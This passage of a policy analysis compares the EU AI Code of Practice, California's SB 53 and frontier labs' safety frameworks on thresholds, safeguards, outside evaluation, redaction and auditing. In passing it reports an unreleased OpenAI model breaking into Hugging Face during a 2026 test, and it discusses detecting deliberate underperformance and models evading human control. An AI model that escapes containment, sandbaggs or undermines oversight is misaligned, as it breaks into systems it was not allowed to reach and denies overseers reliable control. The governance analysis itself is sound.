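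A company may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator, and it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when its model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model". This can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The second exception will help providers of smaller models more than companies at the frontier, whose new models usually score higher than their old ones.

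The Code requires signatories to set a security goal that includes, at a minimum, protection against insiders and against a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. This group has several months, up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Signatories must also consider "other expected threat actors", which leaves it open to argument whether they should expect a foreign intelligence service.

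Appendix 4 lists protective measures. Among other things, a company must keep a register of every device that holds a copy of an unreleased model's weights, encrypt stored weights, review who has access to them at least every six months, and run background checks on staff who could reach them. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. These requirements do not apply if anyone can download a more capable model from another developer. An auditor can check most of the listed measures without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

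Many of the remaining requirements refer to the "state of the art". The framework must meet this standard, and so must the methods a company uses to test models, work out how harm might occur, and estimate its likelihood. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best.

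This prevents a company from defending an old test by saying that its framework has always used it. If researchers develop a better way to detect deliberate underperformance, signatories have to keep up even if nobody has amended the Code. But an auditor must first establish what the forefront is, and specialists may disagree. Much of the relevant work also happens inside the audited companies, which may know of better methods they have not published.

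### What the signatory still decides

The signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable", and its glossary defines acceptance criteria only as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. One company could accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that its model contributes to a deadly epidemic, while another accepts only one in a million. Neither would have to state its figure, because the Code requires risk tiers to be measurable but allows qualitative estimates of the risk they represent, such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

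Signatories also choose where to put their tiers, how many scenarios to study, which safeguards to use and how large a safety margin to add. The Code requires most of these choices to be "appropriate". Its glossary defines this as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of systemic risk assessment" or mitigation, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

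Under this definition, a filter that anyone can bypass with a well-known trick is not suitable for preventing misuse, whatever the company claims in its framework. The AI Office can challenge the filter on that ground, whereas a Californian official would first have to find a statement in the framework that the filter contradicted.

The definition gives much weaker guidance on how much a company must do. Whether a safeguard is suitable and necessary depends on its purpose, and the purpose of mitigation is to make risks acceptable. To decide whether a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests is enough, an auditor needs to know how much risk may remain, and must use the company's own criteria to find out. The word "necessary" can also favour the company. In EU law a measure is generally necessary only if no less burdensome one would work as well, so a provider could argue that another month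 of testing was unnecessary.

The definition of "appropriate" also does not consistently require the most advanced methods, since it mentions best practice as one way to meet it. However, signatories recognise in the recitals, the Code's introductory principles, that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This supports a stricter reading, as does the principle of interpreting the measures in light of their purpose. The AI Office can develop that reading through guidance and individual cases.

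Signatories to the EU Code must justify their acceptance criteria in the framework. They must also keep track of key decisions and their reasons for relying on particular methods, so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly define compliance through their own criteria. She writes that they do not have to disclose, as decisions, what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. For signatories, that overstates the gap. Her complaint is more persuasive about comparison, because two companies can keep complete records and still define "safe" in ways that nobody can readily compare.

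### Help with biological weapons, step by step

Suppose a signatory has trained a new model and wants to release it in Europe. The signatory must assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because this is one of the four risks the Code specifies.

The company first writes scenarios. In one, a person without laboratory training grows and releases a known pathogen. In another, a trained biologist alters a virus to make it spread more easily. The company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model, for instance by interviewing biosecurity experts and reviewing what other models can do.

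Next, the company tests the model. It removes the refusals, as an attacker might, and recruits 200 novices to plan a series of laboratory tasks. Of the 100 who may use only internet search, 20 succeed, compared with 30 of the 100 who can also use the model. An independent laboratory with expertise in biology spends 20 business days on its own evaluation. The company combines the results with its scenarios and estimates that a successful attack is "unlikely" but would have "very high" impact, a form of estimate the Code permits.

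The company's framework sets the next biological tier at a doubling of novices' success rate. The observed rates of 30% and 20% give a ratio of 1.5, which is below the tier. But with only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the model could have given no help or more than doubled the success rate.

The outcome now depends on the safety margin. If the company uses the upper end of the interval, 2.5, it has to treat the tier as reached. If it instead lowers the tier by 10%, to 1.8, the model passes because the observed value is 1.5. Both methods include a margin. The AI Office could reasonably object that 10% is too little for such an imprecise trial, and that the sample was too small for a rigorous evaluation. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.9, and the model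 would stay below a doubling even if the company used the upper end. But the Code doesn't set a sample size or a formula for the margin.

If the company uses the upper end and treats the tier as reached, that alone does not prevent a release. The company applies the safeguards its framework lists for the tier: it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the answers, and gives specialists fuller access only after checking who they are. It then has skilled testers attack these safeguards. It must also protect the weights against theft. It then repeats the risk assessment with the safeguards in place.

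If the company determines that the remaining risk is acceptable, it can release the model, but must justify this in detail in its Model Report to the AI Office. If not, it must hold the model back and keep working on it. After a release, it must monitor for new evidence of misuse and normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

The table shows what SB 53 would have required of the same company at each step.

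| Step in the Code | What SB 53 would have required |
|---|---|
| Identifying the risk | Cover expert-level help with a biological weapon, but only if the risk meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Scenarios and background research | No specific requirement |
| Testing the model | Describe how the company assesses whether a model has reached a threshold; no standard of rigour, and no duty to test without refusals |
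| Independent evaluation | Describe how the company approaches using third parties; no test of independence |
| Estimating likelihood and severity | No specific requirement |
| Tier and safety margin | Describe how the company defines its thresholds; no duty to make them measurable, justify them or add a margin |
| Safeguards | Describe how the company applies mitigations based on its test results; no duty to test them under attack |
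| Protecting the weights | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights; the company chooses which attackers to plan for |
| Deciding whether to release | Describe how the company reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations; no duty to hold the model back |
| Monitoring after release | Describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents; no duty to give outside evaluators continuing access |

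A company can reduce these differences by using the same document in the EU and California. SB 53 does not require a tier at a doubling or a rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk. But if the company includes them in the framework it publishes in California, its duty to comply with that framework covers them too.

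## What developers wrote to meet the requirements

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its frontier AI framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that "sufficiently minimize risk". Because the promise is in its SB 53 framework, California's Attorney General can now enforce it.

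Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks. The companies differ in how much they wrote specifically for the law and how much they left in a general policy. This division affects how much of each company's safety policy a legal audit would cover.

### Legal documents and voluntary policies

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 came into force. It also keeps an older policy, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) describes this policy as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the policy because it no longer fitted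 the systems OpenAI was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic had earlier separated its compliance document from its voluntary policy. On 19 December 2025, it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), no other major AI company had yet explained how it would comply. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

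Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Google does not present it as written for SB 53 or the Code, and seems not to have written a separate document for either. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tentatively welcomes this and calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of separate documents unnecessary.

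In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates the previous version to 3 February 2025. Meta's announcement of the new framework, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention any law.

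xAI also had a framework before SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names it among five companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

| Company | Document | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Compliance with SB 53 and other rules |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Voluntary policy |
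| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | SB 53 framework and public summary for the Code |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | The company's own approach, which can go beyond the law |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | General policy on severe risks |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 8 April 2026 | General policy on severe risks |

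### Coverage of California's ten elements

The table compares what OpenAI's and Google's documents contain on each of California's ten elements. The comparison is useful because, of the two companies, only OpenAI wrote its document for SB 53.

| Element | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as influences | Adopts the goals of a security scale from RAND, a research organisation |
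| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation | "Critical" levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for stealth |
| Mitigations based on results | "Appropriate" mitigations, not listed by tier | A recommended security level for each critical level; a process for choosing other safeguards |
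| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Documents why the remaining risk is acceptable | An internal body must accept the remaining risk |
| Third parties | "May solicit" outside input | Involves outside experts "as needed" |
| Updating | Yearly assessment of the framework; considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models | Yearly review; a two-part test for when a new version of a model needs a full assessment |
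| Security of weights | Encryption, approval by several people, logging, physical controls | Security levels, with examples of measures |
| Critical safety incidents | Separate response plan, summarised from detection to reporting | Brief references to monitoring, response and reporting |
| Internal governance | Names the responsible companies and some boards and committees | States that it has allocated responsibilities, without naming who holds them |
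| Internal use | Covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that models evade oversight | Assesses high-risk internal uses once a model reaches certain levels |

Both documents contain something on every element, so an audit that checked only whether each element was present would find little to report. Google's passage on incidents is the most doubtful, because it mostly explains that the company tries to learn from monitoring. A California official could reasonably ask for the response procedure, unless Google describes it in another document it treats as part of its framework.

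Some of OpenAI's entries also lack detail. The framework does not identify who makes the final decision to release a model, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on governing deployment. Its definition of systemic risk mentions more than 50 fatalities but leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts. That omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI states elsewhere that the term includes catastrophic risks under SB 53.

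### Thresholds

The public can check a company's statement only against published evidence. An auditor with access to records and staff can check more, but neither can settle a question that the company has left to its own judgement.

OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons begins when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. An auditor can check whether a trial used that baseline. A trial whose control group used a 2025 chatbot, for example, did not. But OpenAI does not publish how much help is "meaningful", so two careful readers could disagree about whether the result of the earlier hypothetical trial, 30% against 20%, reaches the tier.

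OpenAI calls its cyberattack tiers "measurable thresholds", although the published versions contain no figures. It writes that it sets levels of test performance in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. An auditor could ask for these internal figures and check that OpenAI set them before running the tests. But the final decision reflects a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the preset level would not prove that OpenAI had to treat the tier as reached.

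OpenAI is more cautious about uncertainty than the wording of its tiers suggests. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later draw out more. It also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, but it gives that as an example of a safety margin and does not promise to always do so.

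A model reaches Google's critical level for weapons when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in "reference scenarios", to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The framework does not include the scenarios or a figure for severe harm. The new tracked level for weapons uses almost the same words but refers to "significant" harm, and the GovAI commentary rightly objects that Google does not explain the difference. Google also sets internal alert thresholds, which should warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may respond by changing the alert threshold. An auditor should therefore check past alert thresholds as well as current ones.

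The same commentary criticises Google's tracked level for stealth, which applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. Google does not name the tests it would use, but the wording sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company. An auditor could ask what evidence ruled the danger out, and if that evidence was weak or missing, the company would have to treat its model as having reached the level.

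A model reaches Google's highest level for AI research when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. An auditor inside the company could compare a team's recent projects and budget with what the model did on similar work, but the public could not.

One threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy looks numerical. It applies to AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities. An auditor would still need an agreed way to measure overall AI progress. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for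 AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and identifies the threat scenarios that could lead to them. That should make its assessments easier to follow, because an expert can ask whether Meta missed a plausible scenario. Meta reported that its tests "confirm" that its model Muse Spark lacks the autonomy needed to pose loss-of-control risks. Outsiders can criticise the tests described in Meta's report, but Meta chooses how much autonomy counts as enough to pose those risks.

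### Safeguards tied to thresholds

The Code requires a framework to outline the safeguards a company would need at each tier. OpenAI's public document describes most tiers and gives examples, but it promises only "appropriate" safeguards without outlining them for each tier. OpenAI may have included these outlines in the full framework for the AI Office, since the public version is a summary. A sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on the Code and sets out both tiers and safeguards for each systemic risk.

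OpenAI's Astra model shows why it matters that the Frontier Governance Framework lists no safeguards for its third cyberattack tier. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, which is almost exactly how the Frontier Governance Framework describes tier 3. OpenAI wrote that the Critical designation requires stronger safeguards, but an auditor relying on the legal document would have no list to check them against and would have to decide whether OpenAI's choices were "appropriate".

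The passages on protecting weights are more useful to an auditor because engineers can check each measure they describe. OpenAI writes that it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, screens personnel, and runs models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default. An obvious place to start would be the configuration records from a 2026 test in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published more about its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes containment during research, monitoring of internal use, and protections after release. Publishing this does not by itself make it part of the SB 53 framework.

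Google ties security to its critical levels more explicitly. It recommends "security level 2+" for models that reach a critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Security level 2+ builds on RAND's second security level by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends security level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can automate Google's research teams.

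These are recommendations, and Google can accept a lower level if it "otherwise assess[es]" that its security is adequate, for instance because it matches the security of comparable models, or if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Falling short of the recommended level would therefore not in itself show that Google had broken its framework. An auditor would also have to find that nobody had made the alternative assessment, or that no reasonable person could have reached its conclusion. The framework also uses RAND's goals without adopting the concrete measures RAND lists, so an auditor cannot simply work through those measures.

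For other safeguards, Google describes a process in which its staff develop them, test them, and estimate the remaining risk. If a model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before an external release. An auditor can check whether the safety case existed, when the body approved it, and whether the release came later. These checks don't establish whether the argument was good, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

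In that assessment, Google may consider whether another company has already released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful company would set the level for the rest, which could weaken the standard over time. California's exclusion for information already available elsewhere avoids this problem because other foundation models do not count as a source.

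Meta promises to deploy models only when they meet the standards in its framework. It tests them before and after adding safeguards, and its new Safety & Preparedness Reports are supposed to cover the results, the reasons for release and where testing fell short. Anyone can check whether Meta publishes a report with each major model, and whether the report includes results from both before and after safeguards were added.

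Anthropic's voluntary policy used to tie safeguards more strictly to capability thresholds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions set out the safety and security mitigations each capability level would require. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, puts more weight on published safety goals and on reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. An auditor could learn more about overall risk from such a report than from a list of safeguards, but a failure to use a listed safeguard is easier to prove.

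### Assessment by third parties

OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that this "may include independent third-party evaluators". It is hard to see how the company could break this promise, since it could consult nobody for a year and still comply. The passage is slightly more informative than the invented example of a thin sentence on third parties in the discussion of SB 53, because it lists ways experts might help, such as attacking safeguards or advising OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

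Google involves internal and external experts "as needed" and engages outside bodies, including governments, "where appropriate". The GovAI commentary points out that Google does not explain when outsiders would take part, what they would do or what information they would receive. Meta likewise includes external experts in its threat modelling "where appropriate". For all three companies, an auditor could report who was consulted but would have no stated minimum to compare this with.

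Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports. It must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. An auditor could use records of these decisions to establish whether the trust asked for a review, whether one took place and who chose the reviewer. The trust is part of Anthropic's governance but is at least separate from the managers whose work the reviewer would examine.

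OpenAI and Google have both signed the Code, which requires them to seek independent evaluation unless an exception applies. The permissive wording in their public documents doesn't remove that duty, but neither company states there when it thinks an exception applies.

New York requires a description "in detail", so these passages may be less likely to satisfy its law than California's. The phrase "as needed" could describe an approach, but it gives almost no detail about who decides what is needed, or on what grounds.

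### What separate documents do to an audit

When Illinois begins requiring audits in 2028, auditors will check compliance with the state's framework section. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the relevant document would be the one each company wrote for the law. A commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy would normally fall outside the audit, even if it is more important. For example, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed the Frontier Governance Framework without checking whether Astra had the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires.

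It is arguable whether OpenAI's legal framework includes any of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal one refers to the other for details of governance, so a regulator might say that at least the relevant appendix is part of the legal framework. But OpenAI states more clearly that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework", which supports the narrower reading. The question matters in practice because a watchdog accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaching SB 53, which the company denied. The dispute concerned a model that had reached "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). The legal document published in May does not use that category.

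There are reasonable arguments for keeping two documents. Anthropic and OpenAI want policies that can go beyond the law or use different definitions. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. If ambitious sentences exposed a company to penalties, its lawyers would probably remove some of those sentences. A voluntary policy also lets a company try a new method of assessing risk before it knows whether the method works.

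Because Google has a single document, an auditor can't end up reading the weaker of two texts. But its commitments can still be weak, as the exceptions to its security levels show. Legal exposure may not have caused those exceptions, since companies wrote flexible policies before any law applied. Still, they suggest that merging two documents would not be enough to give an auditor firmer criteria. Companies would help auditors more by copying their most checkable voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's procedure for external review, into the legal document.

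Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures companies cannot quietly abandon their safety commitments. The act does this only for commitments in the framework it requires. Two months later, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did so openly and published its reasons, but it described the policy as voluntary.

### Studies that map and score frameworks

The most detailed published comparisons of frameworks predate the current documents, so they mainly show what companies did before the law applied. Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

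The result shows that the draft asked for little that was entirely new to the industry, but not that five companies already complied. A relevant passage might cover only part of a measure, and Stelling and colleagues stated that they were not assessing legal compliance. The method also combines documents from many companies, so it can find a precedent for almost every measure even if no single company follows most of them.

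Stelling, Murray and colleagues tested quality more directly in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

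The most common omissions included numerical limits on acceptable risk and thresholds at which a company would pause development. Both would help an auditor judge whether a framework is adequate, but SB 53 requires neither, so a framework with a very low score could still satisfy California's law. The percentages depend on how the researchers chose and weighted their criteria. The finding that companies rarely state how much risk they accept depends less on those choices, and it still holds after the 2026 documents from OpenAI and Google.

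The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, assessed more recent frameworks in July 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller documents, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits. The institute's campaigning is a reason for some caution, but the texts of the OpenAI and Google frameworks support its complaints about thresholds and who has authority over decisions.

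### What changed once the law applied

None of the five companies wrote its first framework because of SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists versions from 2025, includes all five among the twelve companies with published policies. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise practices that leading developers already followed. The law's effect is hard to isolate because lawmakers borrowed from companies' policies. If a sentence in a company's later framework resembles the statute, it may have come from the statute or from the industry practice the statute was based on.

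OpenAI's wording is the clearest evidence of legal influence. Its framework uses the same four risk areas as the Code, and its definition of the risk from weapons closely follows the Code's appendix. Its definition of loss of control also includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, a list that comes from SB 53. The headings in its table of security measures correspond to those in the Code's appendix on security.

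The law therefore made OpenAI cover more subjects than the three in its Preparedness Framework, but the new material is less developed than the old. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable ones. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. That may well be true, but the Code makes no exception for it. Most of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are "exploratory". For nuclear weapons, it explains that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

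Much of the rest is existing text with new labels. The second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, and the third tier for cyberattacks repeats its Critical threshold. The relabelling still has a legal effect, because the duty to comply now covers those definitions.

Google's changes are harder to attribute to the requirements. Version 3.1 added a governance section, which both SB 53 and the Code require, but the section is a single paragraph that names no decision-maker. According to the GovAI commentary, the clearer account of risk management makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its legal duties. The security change is more substantial. Earlier versions recommended RAND's security level 2 for misuse risks, while version 3.1 adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups,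 the same kinds of attacker that the Code requires signatories to plan for. The Code is a plausible cause, but the commentary also notes growing concern about insider threats, which could have led Google to the same decision.

Meta added loss of control, one of the harms in California's definition, and began promising reports similar to the transparency reports SB 53 requires. It said it added loss of control because its models had become more autonomous. Two omissions suggest that Meta did not build the document around either set of rules. The document doesn't list manipulation, which the Code covers but which Meta, as a non-signatory, has less reason to include. It also doesn't list radiological or nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers. Meta could argue that its models pose no foreseeable and material risk of that kind, but an auditor would want to see where it had reached that conclusion.

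Anthropic wrote a new legal document but described much of its content as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The list of risks it announced does not include manipulation, even though Anthropic signed the Code, which covers that risk. Anthropic may have addressed manipulation in the framework it gives the AI Office, which signatories do not have to publish in full.

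## Publishing, redacting and rewriting the framework

OpenAI's public summary does not show whether its full Safety and Security Framework outlines safeguards for each risk tier. The AI Office can check, because signatories must give it the complete document. In California, the published framework is usually the only version that anyone outside the company receives. The two systems therefore differ in who can notice when a company departs from its framework or rewrites it to make it easier to meet.

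### Who receives which documents

A large frontier developer must publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Most of this resembles ordinary product documentation.

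Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for the model being released. These summaries matter most to an auditor because they show how the developer applied the framework's general promises to a particular release. Developers can include them in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

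A company does not need a transparency report for a model it only uses internally. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

The public has no right to see these summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law, along with critical safety incident reports and whistleblower reports. Starting in 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents, but the act does not require that report to cover internal use. The act expressly allows officials to pass individual incident reports to lawmakers and the federal government, but has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries.

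Some secrecy is justified because a summary could reveal what an unreleased model can do or where the company's oversight is weak. But the public is least entitled to information about unreleased models, and one of them broke into Hugging Face in 2026, in one of the year's most serious incidents. Companies can choose to disclose more. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that cover some models it uses only internally, and Williams and Freund find their contents broadly consistent with what SB 53 requires companies to report confidentially.

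Signatories to the EU Code must give the regulator much more. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. Under Measure 7.7, the signatory must give the office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, and can redact this report only where national security laws require it. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first submits an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

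The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. In practice, the signatory is the first to decide whether publication is necessary, and it could argue that the AI Office's access is enough. Outside researchers could reply that they can't find the flaws in a safeguard that nobody has described to them.

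| Document | Public | Regulator | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework | Published text, with any redactions | The same text | Unredacted text and the internal procedures behind it |
| California: transparency report | Summaries of assessments and results | The same summaries | Full assessments and test records |
| California: internal-use risk | Nothing | Confidential summaries | The assessments themselves |
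| EU: framework | A summary, if necessary | Unredacted text and updates | Unredacted text and all earlier versions |
| EU: Model Report | A summary, if necessary | Full report, normally by the time of release | Full report and the evidence for its conclusions |

Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives an auditor an independent right to these documents, so access depends on the company's cooperation. If the company cooperates fully, an auditor in California would see considerably more than state officials routinely do.

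### What a company can redact

SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the developer can without revealing what the redaction protects. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

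Suppose a framework states that a model crosses the biological threshold if it answers 40 of 50 questions correctly on a confidential test. The company has a strong case for redacting the questions, because they could help an attacker or end up in the training data of a later model, but a weaker case for redacting the number 40. The act does not require anyone to review redactions before publication, and a reader who sees only "test details removed for public safety" cannot tell whether the company has hidden the questions or the number.

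The five-year rule helps auditors. When audits begin in Illinois in 2028, an auditor could ask for a passage that a company removed from its 2026 framework, and the company should still have it. The rule doesn't cover test records or superseded drafts that the company never put in a published document.

These rules are also limited because a company can only redact what it has written. A developer that promises "at least 30 specialists will attack our safeguards" must mark and justify any removal of the number, but it would have nothing to redact if it had promised only that "specialists will attack our safeguards". Leaving out details is even easier in transparency reports, because the act requires only summaries. An auditor who finds no redactions should therefore not conclude that the company has been open.

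Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows redaction on looser grounds than the act, because its list of reasons is explicitly not exhaustive. But it also provides for an outside opinion on the redactions, which the act does not. When Anthropic commissions an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewer receives a nearly unredacted version and publishes a view on whether the redactions were justified and whether they affect any disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions.

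Version 3.0 required this review only if a report covered "highly capable" models and was "significantly redacted". A report was significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether a report meets that description. The definition of "significantly redacted" would still make a good test for redactions under SB 53.

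### What readers can check

Published documents are good evidence of what a framework contains. Anyone can compare a Californian framework with the ten required elements, and the company has to acknowledge any redactions. In Europe, a passage missing from the public summary proves less, because the full framework may contain it.

Transparency reports are much weaker evidence of adherence, since the company is describing its own conduct. A reader can check whether a report appeared on time and whether it mentions outside evaluators. But if the company promised in its framework to give those evaluators four weeks, it might not disclose in the report that they had only three.

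Most of what the public knows about lapses comes from companies that chose to disclose them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four instances in which it had not fully met the first version of its policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either lapse. Constantin reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had not been running its new monitoring on the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. No transparency report would have revealed this, because OpenAI had not released the model.

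To judge adequacy, a reader needs to know the threshold, the test results and why the company accepted the remaining risk. SB 53 requires a summary of the results but not the company's reasons. A company could report that its model "did not reach our biological threshold" without saying what the threshold was or how close the model came. The Code requires the reasons for accepting the risk in the Model Report, so the AI Office is in a much better position than the public to question them.

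### Can a company lower its own bar?

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change or the justification. The act also does not require companies to number versions, mark what changed or keep old versions online.

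The act does not define "material" either, and an earlier example shows why the definition could matter. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Previously, the only insiders that the policy's third level of security did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that its biological threat scenarios depended on many people getting unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the model's safeguards than from theft of the weights.

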